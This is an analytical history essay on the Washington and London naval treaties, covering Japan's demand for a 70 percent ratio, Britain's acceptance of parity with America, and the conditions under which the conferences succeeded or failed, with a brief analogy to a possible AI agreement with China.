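The Japanese navy had adopted the 70 percent standard by 1907, long before any treaty. Sadao Asada, in his essay for Goldstein and Maurer, traces it to an assumption that a fleet attacking across the Pacific had to be at least 50 percent stronger than the defender. With 10 ships, the Americans would fall short of the 10.5 needed against a Japanese fleet of 7, but would have one more than the 9 needed against a fleet of 6.

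The margin allowed for losses on the way. An American fleet of 10 ships had to lose 3, or 30 percent, before it met a Japanese fleet of 7 on equal terms, and 4, or 40 percent, before it met a fleet of 6 on equal terms. Under the American rule of thumb about distance, a fleet also lost 30 percent of its effectiveness at 3,000 miles from its base.

One ship in ten could matter more than it seems. By the square law of combat, which the British engineer Frederick Lanchester published in 1914, a fleet's strength rises with the square of its numbers, because a larger fleet fires more shells and also gives the enemy more targets to sink. If two fleets of equally good ships fight to the end, the number of ships the winner has left is

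√(larger fleet² − smaller fleet²).

| American ships that arrive | Against 7 Japanese ships | Against 6 Japanese ships |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | America wins with 7.1 left | America wins with 8 left |
| 8 | America wins with 3.9 left | America wins with 5.3 left |
| 7 | Neither side wins | America wins with 3.6 left |
| 6 | Japan wins with 3.6 left | Neither side wins |

If 7 American ships arrived, a Japanese fleet of 7 would fight them to a draw, while a fleet of 6 would lose and leave the Americans with half their ships. The law also shows why Japan put so much effort into submarines and cruisers that could attack during the crossing, because sinking 3 of 10 American ships would cut the fleet's fighting strength from 100 to 49.

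The law assumes that every ship can fire at any enemy ship, which rarely happens in battle. Japanese planners also could not know whether they would sink two or four American ships on the way, and that uncertainty was larger than the single ship in dispute.

Still, American officers reasoned in much the same way. At the Geneva conference of 1927, Rear Admiral Hilary Jones told the Japanese that even 50 percent would practically give them equality in their own waters, so 60 percent was generous. Japanese officers who supported the 1922 treaty also wanted 70 percent in smaller warships. In 1928 a committee under Vice Admiral Nomura Kichisaburo, on which these officers held the majority, called that share "absolutely necessary" for national defence. The figure is hard to dismiss as wounded pride, because the treaty's Japanese supporters defended it and the Americans thought it worth refusing.

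### Kato Kanji and the treaty's opponents

Two unrelated admirals named Kato served in the Japanese delegation at Washington. Kato Tomosaburo, the navy minister, led it, and Vice Admiral Kato Kanji was its chief naval expert. Both knew that America was far richer than Japan. Kato Tomosaburo concluded that Japan would lose any shipbuilding race and should keep a navy it could afford. Kato Kanji replied that America could turn its factories to war after the fighting began, so Japan needed a large fleet before then and had to win early.

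Besides his strategic argument, Kato Kanji held that Japan, as a sovereign nation, had a right to equality. Seventy percent was therefore already a concession, and accepting less would be an "unbearable humiliation." He had his objections wired to Tokyo behind his chief's back, but Kato Tomosaburo had already secured the government's approval through a private channel. On the day Japan accepted 60 percent, Kato Kanji wept and shouted that his war with America had begun and that Japan would have its revenge.

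Kato Tomosaburo died in August 1923, and no other treaty supporter had his authority. Kato Kanji built up a following in the Naval General Staff, the office that drew up war plans, and among officers at sea. As commander of the fleet, he tried to make up for the ratio with dangerous night exercises. During one of them, in August 1927, two cruisers each rammed a destroyer, causing 120 casualties. Afterward, he told his commanders to train even harder.

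Some of the officers' bitterness was about jobs. The navy dismissed many men after the treaty, and the naval academy's 1922 intake was less than a fifth of the previous year's. Three of the young officers involved in the assassination of Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi in May 1932 came from the classes that felt these cuts most.

By 1927 the 70 percent figure had probably become a goal in itself. At Geneva the Japanese delegates worked out a provisional compromise with the British that would have given Japan 68.7 percent overall in smaller warships. Osumi Mineo, the vice-minister in Tokyo and an ally of Kato Kanji, ordered them to withdraw it, calling 70 percent Japan's "long-cherished desire." Osumi could point out that Japan's share in cruisers and destroyers was only 65 percent, but nobody could predict a fleet's losses in crossing the Pacific closely enough to show that Japan was safe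 at 70 percent and in danger just below it.

### The crisis of 1930

The London treaty of 1930 allowed Japan nearly 70 percent of American tonnage overall but only 60 percent in heavy cruisers, and a third less submarine tonnage than the 78,000 tons its navy wanted. The navy had real military grounds for complaint, since it was counting on both types to wear down the American fleet. However, the United States agreed to delay some of its heavy cruisers, which kept Japan's actual ratio in that class above 70 percent until the treaty was due to expire in 1936.

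Kato Kanji, by then chief of the Naval General Staff, compared the offer to a pie crust with no filling. In February 1930 he wrote to Admiral Abo Kiyokazu in London that the issue was no longer naval power as such, but "our national prestige and credibility." This is perhaps the clearest statement that rank mattered for its own sake. But in the same letter he asked Abo to send more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression," which would stir up the public and force the government to take a harder line. He may have sincerely felt insulted, but he was also using the insult to get more ships.

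Prime Minister Hamaguchi Osachi accepted the terms after Emperor Hirohito told him to conclude the treaty quickly for the sake of world peace. During the ratification fight, opponents accused the government of violating the emperor's "right of supreme command" by overruling the Naval General Staff. This accusation turned an argument about cruisers into one about whether civilians could decide the size of the armed forces. According to Roger Dingman's article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Hamaguchi needed help from the emperor, a senior admiral and the last of Japan's elder statesmen to get the treaty through the Privy Council, which advised the emperor.

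In March, Hamaguchi told the navy that he would not change his mind even if it cost him his life. A gunman shot him in November, and he died the following year. The attack shows how dangerous it had become to defend the treaty. It is weaker evidence that the ratio itself offended people, because the campaign against Hamaguchi mixed national pride with fears about defence and the charge that he had defied the emperor.

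The navy helped create this anger but could not control it. *Return to great power competition*, a study of the navy's public relations, finds that rival naval factions argued through friendly journalists after 1922. The navy lost control of the debate after the London conference and the invasion of Manchuria in 1931, and from 1933 it tried to regain control by speaking publicly for itself. Osumi, who became navy minister that year, forced several leading supporters of the treaties into early retirement.

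### The demand for a common upper limit

In 1934 Japan asked for a "common upper limit," the same maximum tonnage for the American, British and Japanese navies. According to Naval Gazing's *Interwar Naval Diplomacy* (2019), Japan also proposed abolishing battleships and aircraft carriers on the grounds that they were offensive weapons. Japan could not have afforded to match American building, so a right to equal tonnage under a high limit would have brought it little beyond recognition of equal rank.

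With a low limit, though, the demand for equality made military sense, because Japan could have reached the limit while the United States would have had to stop there. The French navy had considered the same idea in 1921 and called it a "policy of the poor." The demand is therefore ambiguous.

Japan's decision to leave when the others refused is better evidence that rank mattered, because leaving freed the United States to build as much as it liked. The Nomura committee had warned about this in 1928, when it advised keeping America and Britain "tied down" to the capital-ship ratio even though that ratio gave Japan the smaller fleet. By the square law, a fleet 60 percent as large as its rival has 36 percent of the rival's fighting strength. Japanese planners in 1941 expected a ratio of at most 30 percent in 1944, which would reduce Japan's relative strength to 9 percent.

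The navy's leaders had some military reasons for taking this risk. They wanted battleships larger than the treaty allowed, and America had not yet built up to its own limits. But a navy concerned only with its relative strength should have worried more about what America would build once the limits were gone. Dingman writes that by 1936 years of negotiation had turned navies into "measuring sticks of safety and status," and the Japanese demand is consistent with a concern for both.

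### Naval factions or blocked status?

Asada's explanation centres on a contest within the navy between the Navy Ministry, which had to deal with budgets and diplomacy, and the officers of the fleet and the Naval General Staff, who had to plan for war. He draws on Japanese naval records that earlier historians had not seen. Kato Tomosaburo overruled the fleet and staff officers without convincing them, and after his death Kato Kanji's followers gradually won.

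This account would be doubtful if officers' opinions had little to do with their posts. The two usually matched, but not always. Osumi opposed limits while serving in the ministry, and Yamamoto Isoroku, whom historians often count among the treaty's supporters, urged the navy minister to resign in protest at the 1930 compromise.

The political scientist Steven Ward puts more weight on how other countries treated Japan. In *Status and the Challenge of Rising Powers* (2017), he argues that rising countries turn against international rules when they come to believe that others will never grant them the rank they deserve, a condition he calls status immobility. The belief angers people, and it helps hardliners because moderates can no longer argue that cooperation will bring respect. His main Japanese example is the country's decision to leave the League of Nations in 1933, after the League rejected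 its justification for intervening in Manchuria.

In a round table on Ward's book (Wohlforth, Bajpai and colleagues 2019, *H-Diplo ISSF Round Table*), Kanti Bajpai objects that a wish for status is hard to tell apart from a wish for security, and that Ward uses few original documents. Ward replies that historians have already worked through the documents. He accepts that Japan may have wanted Manchuria for security or wealth, but argues that neither motive explains why Japan left the League. On his theory, hardliners should gain ground after foreign refusals, so evidence that they won before any refusal, or won purely on military grounds, would count against it.

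Japan's departure from the League supports Ward's argument well because it brought no obvious military benefit. The naval treaties fit his argument less well, since leaving them let Japan build bigger ships. The timing is also a problem for Ward, because Kato Kanji was calling the ratio an insult in 1921 and his followers were gaining influence in the navy for years before the League's decision. Ward may explain why the Japanese public and politicians became more receptive to these officers after 1931, while Asada better explains why the officers were there to take advantage of that change.

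### French anger at equality with Italy

France is a useful comparison because its navy lost very little in 1922, yet many French people were furious. Joel Blatt's essay in Goldstein and Maurer describes a series of slights. At the opening session, the French were seated among the British dominions rather than at the main table. Hughes then left them out of the decisive talks for a month, and in mid-December he offered them 175,000 tons of capital ships, the same as Italy and half the 350,000 they had wanted.

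The French navy did not urgently want battleships. It already had about 25 percent more battleship strength than Italy, and it wanted cruisers and submarines to protect the sea routes that would bring troops from North Africa. The navy minister told his colleagues that he would not "spend one centime" building the battleships France was allowed. Prime Minister Aristide Briand accepted the battleship ratio on condition that it did not apply to smaller ships.

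Even so, the nationalist writer Charles Maurras called the conference a second Trafalgar, and anger over it helped bring down Briand's government in January 1922. France ratified the treaty in 1923 with a reservation that the tonnages did not measure the importance of each country's interests at sea. Some of the anger had a practical basis, because critics feared that equality with Italy would spread to cruisers. But Blatt concludes that France lost little at Washington except prestige.

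France nevertheless stayed in the treaty. Its navy could build the ships it wanted, so its admirals had little reason to keep pressing the grievance. The 1930 treaty, however, limited the cruisers and submarines that the Japanese navy's war plan required. The comparison suggests that resentment did the most damage where the armed forces also stood to gain from ending the limits.

### Why Japan accepted inequality twice

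Japan's governments accepted the unequal ratios in both 1922 and 1930, which suggests that low rank was not unbearable. The American immigration law of 1924, which barred Japanese immigrants, was a worse insult than the ratios. In 1919 the Paris peace conference had rejected Japan's proposal for a declaration of racial equality. Oh (2025) notes that, according to theories linking race and status, such barriers push a rising country towards challenging the international order. But Japan stayed in the naval treaties for another ten years after the immigration law.

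Rohan Mukherjee's theory, in *Ascending Order* (2022), fits the early years better. He argues that rising countries cooperate when international institutions admit them and treat them fairly, even if the rules restrict them. In LSE's *Q and A with Dr Rohan Mukherjee on Ascending Order* (2023), he says some of his evidence comes from secret Japanese cables of 1921-22 that the American government deciphered. At Washington, Japan helped to settle the main terms with America and Britain while France waited outside, which may have made a smaller fleet easier to accept. But Japan was still one of the three leading naval powers when it gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the treaty, so exclusion from the talks cannot explain its decision.

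The Japanese governments that accepted the ratios also benefited from them. The 1922 treaty kept new American bases out of the western Pacific and stopped a building race. Kato Tomosaburo had told parliament in 1919 that Japan could not win that race. The ratio also limited the fleet of a much richer rival. This is strong evidence that Japanese leaders could put security and money ahead of rank.

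But such a bargain was hard to defend in public. The unequal ratio of three to five was obvious, while the main benefit to Japan was less visible, since it consisted of ships the United States had not built. The ratio gave Kato Kanji's followers a simple grievance they could use for as long as the treaties lasted, though it did not make Japan's withdrawal inevitable. Any AI agreement that openly fixed China in second place would give its opponents there the same kind of argument.

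## Britain's acceptance of American naval parity

The 1922 treaty gave the United States the naval equality with Britain that it denied Japan. In November 1918 Britain's navy had nearly as much tonnage as all the other major fleets combined, according to Erik Goldstein's essay in Goldstein and Maurer. Just over three years later Britain accepted parity with America in battleships and aircraft carriers, and in 1930 it extended this, with small adjustments, to other warships. In *Britain, America and the Search for Comprehensive Naval Limitation 1927-1936* (1982), Christopher Hall argues that the treaties let Britain give up naval supremacy gracefully in the name of parity, with little friction and little awareness of the loss. He is probably right about the outcome, but the two countries quarrelled badly in the late 1920s, and Britain kept its lead at sea for years after agreeing to parity.

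### Why Britain gave way

The American challenge grew out of the First World War, when Britain's blockade of Germany interfered with American merchant ships while the United States was still neutral. Congress approved a large naval building programme in 1916, and Lisio (2014), in *British Naval Supremacy and Anglo-American Antagonisms, 1914–1930*, sees it as an attempt to build a fleet so strong that Britain could never again interfere with neutral American shipping. Beiriger notes in *Building a Navy 'Second to None'* that the war at sea had also strained American relations with Germany, so Britain was not the only concern.

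Some people on both sides soon compared the rivalry to the race between Britain and Germany before 1914. In a 1919 letter published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, President Wilson's close adviser Edward House wrote to him from England that the English were kind to individual Americans but "dislike us collectively." House thought the war had reduced the great powers from seven to two, and that relations between the two were starting to look like those between Britain and Germany before the war. Sir William Tyrrell of the British Foreign Office later told House that the arguments for a bigger American navy reminded him of "the Tirpitz crowd," the supporters of the admiral who had built Germany's fleet.

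Britain had kept ahead of Germany, but it was much less likely to keep ahead of America. By Hall's figures, it made only a quarter as much steel as the United States in 1913, and the war then weakened its finances. In 1920 the Admiralty admitted privately that the most it could hope for in the near future was a fleet as large as any other country's. The next year the Committee of Imperial Defence, which advised the government on strategy, forecast that America and Japan would become the two leading naval powers within a few years unless the British Empire built more ships. That forecast was partly an argument for building. But Winston Churchill, who wanted new battleships, also warned the Cabinet that the Americans had a good chance of becoming the strongest naval power if they were willing to pay.

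Britain also owed the United States a large war debt. Lord Curzon, the foreign secretary, told Churchill that if Britain insisted on building ships, the Americans could ask it to pay the interest first. The Americans had not threatened to do this, but just before the conference the Cabinet noted that the debt had "an important bearing" on it. Gamble concludes that the meeting of the empire's leaders in the summer of 1921 ended any hope that Canada, Australia and the other self-governing dominions would help pay for a naval race. In *David Lloyd George and the American Naval Challenge*, Maurer (2021) writes that Lloyd George, the prime minister, was determined to avoid a race and overruled his senior naval advisers.

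### What equal fleets meant

Hall argues that parity gave the United States the stronger position because the British fleet had more to do. Britain kept ships in the West Indies, the South Atlantic, the Indian Ocean, the Persian Gulf and the South Pacific, and had to consider what France, Italy and later Germany might do. The United States had no serious rival in its own hemisphere and could move its fleet between oceans through the Panama Canal.

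A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. After 1930 each country had fifteen capital ships. Suppose that Britain had to leave three of them in Europe and fight the whole American fleet with twelve. By Lanchester's square law, the Americans would win with

√(15² − 12²) = 9 ships left.

The example is artificial, because the United States would also have had to hold back ships to watch Japan. Still, it shows that a country with an equal number of ships could be at a large disadvantage in a battle if it had to keep even a fifth of its fleet elsewhere.

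Hall argues that American industry, not the treaties, had made Britain's decline inevitable. In his view, more British building would only have led to American superiority, at a cost Britain could not afford. It would also have antagonised Britain's largest trading partner and main creditor, whose factories Britain would need in another major war. Parity gave the Americans a reason to stop at equality, because supporters of the 1916 programme had wanted a navy "second to none" and an equal fleet met that goal.

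Lisio, by contrast, argues that America offered equality when it was on course for supremacy, and that Britain then used the conferences of the 1920s to preserve its own dominance. He and Hall disagree less than they seem to, because Lisio's study ends in 1930 while Hall's runs to 1936, by which time America was catching up.

### The quarrel over cruisers

The 1922 treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, the ships that mattered most in the old dispute over neutral trade. Britain needed them to protect its imports and blockade an enemy. The United States wanted enough to stop Britain from interfering with American trade in another war.

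By 1927 Britain was willing to accept equality in cruisers, but the two governments disagreed about how many each should have. Britain said it needed 70, or about 500,000 tons, and the Americans wanted 50, or about 400,000 tons. A higher limit would have forced America to spend more to reach equality, while a lower one would have left Britain short of ships to guard its trade routes. During the unsuccessful talks at Geneva that summer, Churchill, then Chancellor of the Exchequer, wrote to the Cabinet that it was right to go on calling war with the United States "unthinkable," but that "everyone knows that this is not true."

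This is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain accepted parity with little friction. Hall himself calls 1927 the low point in relations and thinks the two countries were close to a cruiser race by 1929. The 1922 treaty may have worsened the quarrel by shifting competition from battleships to cruisers.

Yet the British government did not act as though it expected a war. In November 1927 William Bridgeman, the navy minister, said that Britain would not oppose an American cruiser fleet equal to its own and would start only one of the three cruisers planned for that year. Churchill had pressed for this cut in construction, despite his warnings about America. The Foreign Office advised that the United States was the only country with the money and industry to outbuild Britain, and that a naval race would damage Britain's position abroad.

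B. J. C. McKercher, in his essay for Goldstein and Maurer, argues that domestic politics largely decided British policy. Ramsay MacDonald, the Labour leader, attacked the Conservatives for the failure at Geneva and promised better relations with America. He became prime minister after the election of May 1929 and visited President Herbert Hoover that October. The resulting London treaty limited Britain to 50 cruisers, 20 fewer than it had asked for at Geneva. The two leaders left the law of blockade alone, since neither wanted to restrict his own navy in a future war.

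McKercher's evidence suggests the election affected the terms more than the decision to seek an agreement. The Conservative foreign secretary, Austen Chamberlain, had already persuaded his colleagues to explore a deal with America on the rules of blockade, and he and the prime minister had been prepared to go there. When MacDonald went, he took two officials who had advised the Conservatives. McKercher thinks a Conservative government would have bargained harder over the number of cruisers, but neither party wanted a naval race with the United States.

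### British strength after 1922

Britain gave up its claim to the strongest navy well before it lost its lead at sea. John Ferris's *'It is our business in the Navy to command the Seas'* (1996) describes 1919 to 1929 as the last decade of British maritime supremacy. It found that Britain laid down almost twice as much tonnage after the Washington treaty as America and Japan combined, a finding that Dingman reported for the U.S. Naval Institute.

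Figures that Bridgeman gave Parliament in April 1925 (Hansard, 1925) seem to contradict Ferris's comparison. He said the British Empire had laid down 5 cruisers since the end of the war, the United States 10 and Japan 19. But these figures go back to 1918, three years before the Washington conference, and leave out Britain's two new battleships. They also stop before the empire had begun most of the thirteen 10,000-ton cruisers that Britain and Australia received by 1930. Together, these cruisers and the two battleships came to as much as 200,000 tons, while in the mid-1920s Congress funded few of the cruisers it had authorised. The comparison is easy to believe for America. For Japan, which was building steadily, it probably depends more on which years Ferris counts.

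Figures for new tonnage also leave out spending on older ships. Goldrick estimates that between the wars the United States spent over 50% more than Britain on modernising a battleship force of the same size. Britain had to spend more of its money on running its fleet and on a worldwide chain of bases. Its lead in fighting strength was therefore probably smaller than its lead in new ships.

According to Maurer (2012), British admirals in the late 1920s wanted more ships chiefly to balance Japan, and Churchill resisted them because he thought reviving the economy mattered more. British building was therefore not mainly a challenge to America.

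Britain kept its lead until Congress decided to build the ships the treaties allowed. American building increased quickly after the Vinson-Trammell Act of 1934, and by March 1937 the United States had slightly more warship tonnage under construction or funded than Britain. The United States had gained recognition as an equal in 1922, but it got most of the ships more than a decade later. That delay probably made parity easier for Britain to accept, since Britain lost little actual strength at first.

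### How much the treaties explain

Political scientists call it a power transition when a rising country overtakes the leading one. A. F. K. Organski, who developed the idea in *World Politics* (1958), argued that war is most likely when the two are nearly equal and the rising country is dissatisfied with the international order. Graham Allison, in *Destined for War* (2017), counts sixteen cases in five centuries in which a rising power threatened to displace a ruling one. Twelve ended in war, and Britain and America are among the four exceptions.

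The naval history supports Organski's point about dissatisfaction. Britain and the United States had equal limits on their battle fleets for fourteen years without fighting, so near-equality was not enough to cause a war. Parity helped to satisfy the Americans, but other factors also made war unlikely.

Britain had been giving way to the United States long before 1922. During a dispute over Venezuela in 1895-96, the Americans had only three modern battleships, but Britain could not spare ships from home waters to confront them. Afterwards, Britain deferred to American wishes on the Alaskan border and the canal through Central America. It had a further reason for caution because nobody could defend Canada's 3,000-mile border with the United States, which made Canada, as Hall puts it, a hostage in any war between Britain and the United States.

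Distance also made the American fleet less alarming than the German one had been. Germany's ships were just across the North Sea, while an American fleet of the same size was an ocean away. Before 1914 Britain had brought home even its small squadron in the Americas to face the German fleet.

The effect of a shared language and similar institutions is harder to judge. In 1921 the Foreign Office described America as a friend united to Britain by "race, tradition, community of interests and ideals", and Arthur Balfour, who led the British delegation at Washington, believed in a partnership of the English-speaking countries. But Michael Hall's *Anglo-American Relations and Naval Policy, 1919-1930* (1990) compares the two countries to a family, where quarrels can be especially bitter because each side expects more of the other. Sources of friction in the 1920s included Ireland, Middle Eastern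 oil, trade with China and the war debt. Elected government may have helped in a more practical way, since many voters in both countries wanted to spend less on arms.

Common enemies brought the British and American navies together in the 1930s. By 1934-36 the two countries' officers and diplomats were working closely together, which later helped them in the war. But the shared threat came too late to explain the agreements. Britain and America settled the cruiser dispute in 1930, before Japan invaded Manchuria and before Hitler took power.

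War between Britain and America was therefore unlikely with or without the treaties, but the treaties probably prevented a battleship race after 1922 and a cruiser race after 1930. Britain would have lost either race if Congress had kept paying for ships, and would have found it harder to get American help afterwards.

### Why Japan's case was different

Parity between Britain and America worked partly because Britain was giving up a naval supremacy it could no longer afford. The Americans also gave something up by accepting equality, since they could have built a larger fleet than Britain's. Japan could not outbuild either country, so Britain and America had little reason to offer it an equal fleet. The lower ratio they offered gave Japanese officers a lasting grievance.

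An equal Japanese navy would also have been more dangerous to Britain than an equal American one. Japan already dominated its own waters with 60 percent of Britain's tonnage, and with equal tonnage it could have threatened British colonies much further away. Christopher Hall calls the 5:3 ratio "a disastrous mistake" because it offended Japan and still left Britain and America too weak to fight near the Japanese coast. That criticism is fair, but parity would not necessarily have been better. It would have removed the insult but made the military weakness worse, and Japan and the United States would still have been at odds over China.

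## Comparing the four conferences: which conditions produced agreement

The naval powers reached agreement at Washington in 1921-22 and at London in 1930, but they failed at Geneva in 1927, and Japan withdrew from the London conference of 1935-36. The commitment of political leaders probably explains much of why the first two conferences succeeded and Geneva failed. It would not have been enough in 1935-36, because by then Japan wanted a naval balance that Britain and America would not accept.

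### Eight conditions compared

Historians of the conferences have suggested many conditions for agreement, and eight of them come up often:

1. Few parties: only a handful of governments have to agree.
2. Slow, visible weapons: each one takes years to build and is hard to hide.
3. Fiscal pressure: governments want to spend less and see arms as a good place to cut.
4. Public demand: voters and organised groups push for limits.
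5. Leaders' prestige: heads of government have staked their reputations on success.
6. Civilian control: politicians can overrule their admirals.
7. Political settlement: the powers also settle the disputes behind the rivalry.
8. No revisionist power: no country at the talks is set on overturning the existing balance.

Most of the evidence for the scores below comes from three historians. Roger Dingman's article for the U.S. Naval Institute and Christopher Hall's thesis both compare the conferences, and Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, asks why Geneva failed when conferences succeeded both before and after it.

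| Condition | Washington 1921-22 (agreement) | Geneva 1927 (failure) | London 1930 (agreement) | London 1935-36 (Japan left) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few parties | Yes: three powers settled the main terms | Yes: three powers attended | Yes: three powers accepted full limits | Yes: five powers attended |
| Slow, visible weapons | Yes: a battleship took about three years | Yes: cruisers were also hard to hide | Yes: the talks covered the same types of ship | Yes: large warships still took years |
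| Fiscal pressure | Yes: Japan's navy took a third of the budget | Partly: Britain wanted savings, but America was booming | Yes: the 1929 crash made governments look for cuts | No: naval budgets were rising |
| Public demand | Yes: Congress called for talks | Partly: American peace groups had other priorities | Mostly: strong in Britain and America, weaker in Japan | No: Japan had no lobby for limits |
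| Leaders' prestige | Yes: Harding needed a success | No: Coolidge and Baldwin paid little attention | Yes: MacDonald led the British delegation | No: Roosevelt and Baldwin kept their distance |
| Civilian control | Yes: Hughes kept admirals as advisers | Partly: an admiral was an American delegate | Yes: Hoover and Hamaguchi overruled their admirals | No: admirals set Japan's terms |
| Political settlement | Yes: treaties on China and the Pacific islands | No: the talks covered only ships | No: the leaders left the law of blockade alone | No: the dispute over China was still open |
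| No revisionist power | Yes: Japan accepted 60 percent | Yes: Japan wanted 70 percent but offered compromises | Mostly: Japan's cabinet accepted the terms, but its naval staff did not | No: Japan demanded equal fleets |

Leaders' prestige was at stake at every conference that produced agreement and at none that failed. Fiscal pressure, public demand and civilian control fit the results closely, but not exactly. The presence of a revisionist power helps explain the failure of 1935-36 but not that of 1927. A new political settlement was clearly not essential for signing a treaty, since the powers signed one without it in 1930.

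### Few powers and visible ships

All four conferences involved few parties and visible ships, so these conditions cannot explain why two of the conferences failed, though they may still have been necessary for agreement. Robert Farley, in 19FortyFive's *Asia's Arms Race*, writes that the 1922 treaty benefited greatly from battleships being easy to define and hard to hide. Hall adds that no country could build warships quickly or easily convert merchant ships into them.

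A fifth conference gives some support to this view. About sixty countries met at Geneva between 1932 and 1934 and tried and failed to limit armies and air forces as well as navies. Almost every country had an army, factories could produce weapons and aircraft much faster than ships, and delegates argued at length over how to control civil aviation. But Hitler also came to power during the talks, so the number of countries and the type of weapon may not have caused the failure.

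Both advantages were weaker by 1935 than the table suggests. Navies could count one another's ships but could not easily check how much the ships weighed, and Japan was building some over the limit. In 1933, according to Fanning, American and British delegates discussed a plan for checking compliance but could not agree on how to punish a country that cheated. Navies outside the treaties had been negligible in 1922, but they mattered more by 1935 because Germany was rebuilding its fleet. That worried France, and any French response would worry Britain.

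### Why Geneva failed and London succeeded

The conferences of 1927 and 1930 are the most useful pair to compare because the same three countries argued mainly about cruisers at both. At Geneva in 1927, the Americans wanted large cruisers with 8-inch guns, while the British wanted many smaller ones with 6-inch guns.

President Calvin Coolidge followed the talks from South Dakota in the summer of 1927. His secretary of state, Frank Kellogg, thought the United States could make use of smaller cruisers, which might have made a deal possible. But Kellogg decided that he did not understand all the technical questions and had to accept the navy's opinion. Coolidge ruled out changing the American proposal and was content to "leave others with the responsibility for its rejection."

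The British prime minister, Stanley Baldwin, was about to leave for Canada when his Cabinet called its delegates home. The Cabinet then sided with Churchill and Admiral David Beatty, the head of the navy, on guns. In the last days of the talks, Japan proposed a pause in building until 1931, but Britain and America refused. After the conference Robert Cecil, one of the British delegates, resigned from the government in disgust.

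Fanning concludes that the main difference between the Washington conference and the 1927 Geneva conference was the leaders' determination. He does not think the American delegates at Geneva were bad enough to explain the failure. Dingman agrees about the leaders but also blames poor preparation and bad temper. Just before the conference, Admiral Hilary Jones threatened the Japanese with an arms race backed by America's "unlimited wealth" if they refused a 60 percent ratio in smaller warships.

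A different explanation for the failure at Geneva in 1927 is that the United States had less to bargain with than in 1921. In 1921 it could offer to scrap a large fleet of unfinished battleships, and other governments feared what would happen if it completed them. Austen Chamberlain, then Britain's finance minister, had little doubt that the Americans "would outstrip us in the race," as Maurer and Maurer quote him. In 1927 Britain had the lead in cruisers, and Kellogg noted that his country had nothing to offer. Congress reacted to the failure by passing the largest naval construction bill in a decade, so by 1930 Britain had more reason to settle.

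This explanation works well for the first three conferences but less well for the last. The United States had approved 102 new warships in 1934, and Japan left the treaties anyway. A threat to build helps only if the other side believes it, and according to Maurer and Maurer, Japanese naval leaders had come to doubt that American politicians would build a large navy.

The leaders of 1930 also tried to avoid the mistakes of 1927. MacDonald, whose Labour government lacked a majority in Parliament, needed a foreign policy success and led the British delegation himself. Hoover sent his secretaries of state and the navy. He chose Admiral William Pratt as an adviser, although other admirals disliked Pratt for defending the 1922 treaty. Jones had been a delegate at Geneva, but the U.S. Senate's *London Naval Treaty of 1930* lists him only as a naval adviser at London. Hoover overruled his navy's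 senior officers and accepted fewer cruisers with 8-inch guns and more with 6-inch guns.

Public demand probably helped, though less than the leaders did. In 1926 and 1927 American peace groups were busy with other causes, such as getting the United States into the World Court and settling an oil dispute with Mexico. The failure at Geneva drew their attention to navies, and Hall thinks public pressure in Britain and America peaked in 1930. But Fanning, who studied these groups closely, considers them less important than memories of the First World War and the wish to save money.

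### The 1930 compromise between Reed and Matsudaira

Once Britain and America had settled their dispute, the main obstacle was Japan's demand for 70 percent of American strength in smaller warships, including heavy cruisers. After the formal sessions deadlocked, Senator David Reed, an American delegate, and Matsudaira Tsuneo, the Japanese ambassador in London, worked out a compromise in private talks.

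Japan would get 367,050 tons of cruisers, destroyers and submarines against America's 526,200, or 69.75 percent. It was only 1,290 tons short of 70 percent, about the size of one destroyer. In heavy cruisers Japan would accept 108,400 tons against America's 180,000, or 60 percent, but the Americans promised to build their last three ships slowly. Each of these ships was to be about 10,000 tons. If the United States finished them on the earliest dates in the treaty, the balance would change as follows:

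| Year | American heavy cruisers, tons | Japan's tonnage as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 1935 | 150,000 | 72% |
| 1936 | 160,000 | 68% |
| 1937 | 170,000 | 64% |
| 1938 | 180,000 | 60% |

The Americans could tell the Senate that they had kept the 60 percent ratio for heavy cruisers, and the Japanese government could tell its navy that it would have more than 70 percent until the next conference, due in 1935. But the compromise gave Japan a strong reason to demand better terms in 1935, because its share would fall every year after that.

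Civilian control in Tokyo was essential to the agreement. The navy minister was in London, and Prime Minister Hamaguchi was temporarily filling in for him, which allowed the cabinet to accept the compromise. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of state, also hinted that Britain and America would sign without Japan if it refused. To get the treaty ratified, the Japanese government had to win some of the navy's consent by promising it more money.

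### What codebreaking added

American codebreakers read Japan's secret telegrams during the Washington conference, and British codebreakers read them during the London conference of 1930. In 1921 a small American office under Herbert Yardley learned the lowest battleship ratio Tokyo would accept. The NSA's history *The Black Chamber* (2021) describes the telegrams as of "mixed importance," because some translations were late and covered what newspapers had already printed, but credits them with helping the Americans hold Japan to its minimum. Markle (1985), in *Signals Intelligence and the Washington Naval Conference*, thinks they mainly confirmed decisions Hughes had already made, since his plan changed little during the talks. Knowing Japan's minimum may still have made it easier for Hughes to wait.

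Stimson closed Yardley's office in 1929, so the Americans had no such help at London. According to Webster's *British Signals Intelligence and the London Naval Conference, 1930*, the British intercepted and decoded 397 telegrams from the visiting delegations and could read almost everything the Japanese sent. In a commentary published with Webster's paper, the historian John Ferris traces the idea of delaying the American cruisers to Robert Craigie, a British diplomat. Craigie knew from the telegrams that both governments wanted a deal, and he secretly suggested the idea to the Japanese as a fallback.

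Slow decoding limited what codebreaking could do. On 8 February the Japanese navy ministry told its delegates that if Britain and America conceded nothing, the best plan was to leave little hope of agreement. The British took five weeks to decode this message, and by then Reed and Matsudaira had reached their compromise. Ferris concludes that intelligence affected what the British did but not what happened in Tokyo, where the cabinet would have accepted the terms anyway.

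Codebreaking also cannot explain why some conferences succeeded and others failed. Alastair Denniston, who ran the British codebreaking office, recalled that it had supplied Japan's views at every big conference in Washington, London or Geneva up to 1931. If he included the 1927 naval talks, the British knew Japan's position then too, but this would not have helped them much because their main quarrel was with the Americans.

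Yardley revealed in a 1931 book that the Americans had read Japan's telegrams. Ferris argues that this revelation discredited the 1922 treaty in Japan and made the politicians who had supported it look incompetent or disloyal.

### The loss of fiscal pressure by 1936

In the 1920s most politicians and economists thought that governments should balance their budgets, and that money spent on arms would do more good in private business. When a slump reduced tax revenue, governments looked for something to cut, and naval limits became more attractive. This happened in 1921 and again after the American stock market crashed in October 1929. Dingman writes that naval limits then seemed the easiest way to reduce government spending, which people expected to restore prosperity.

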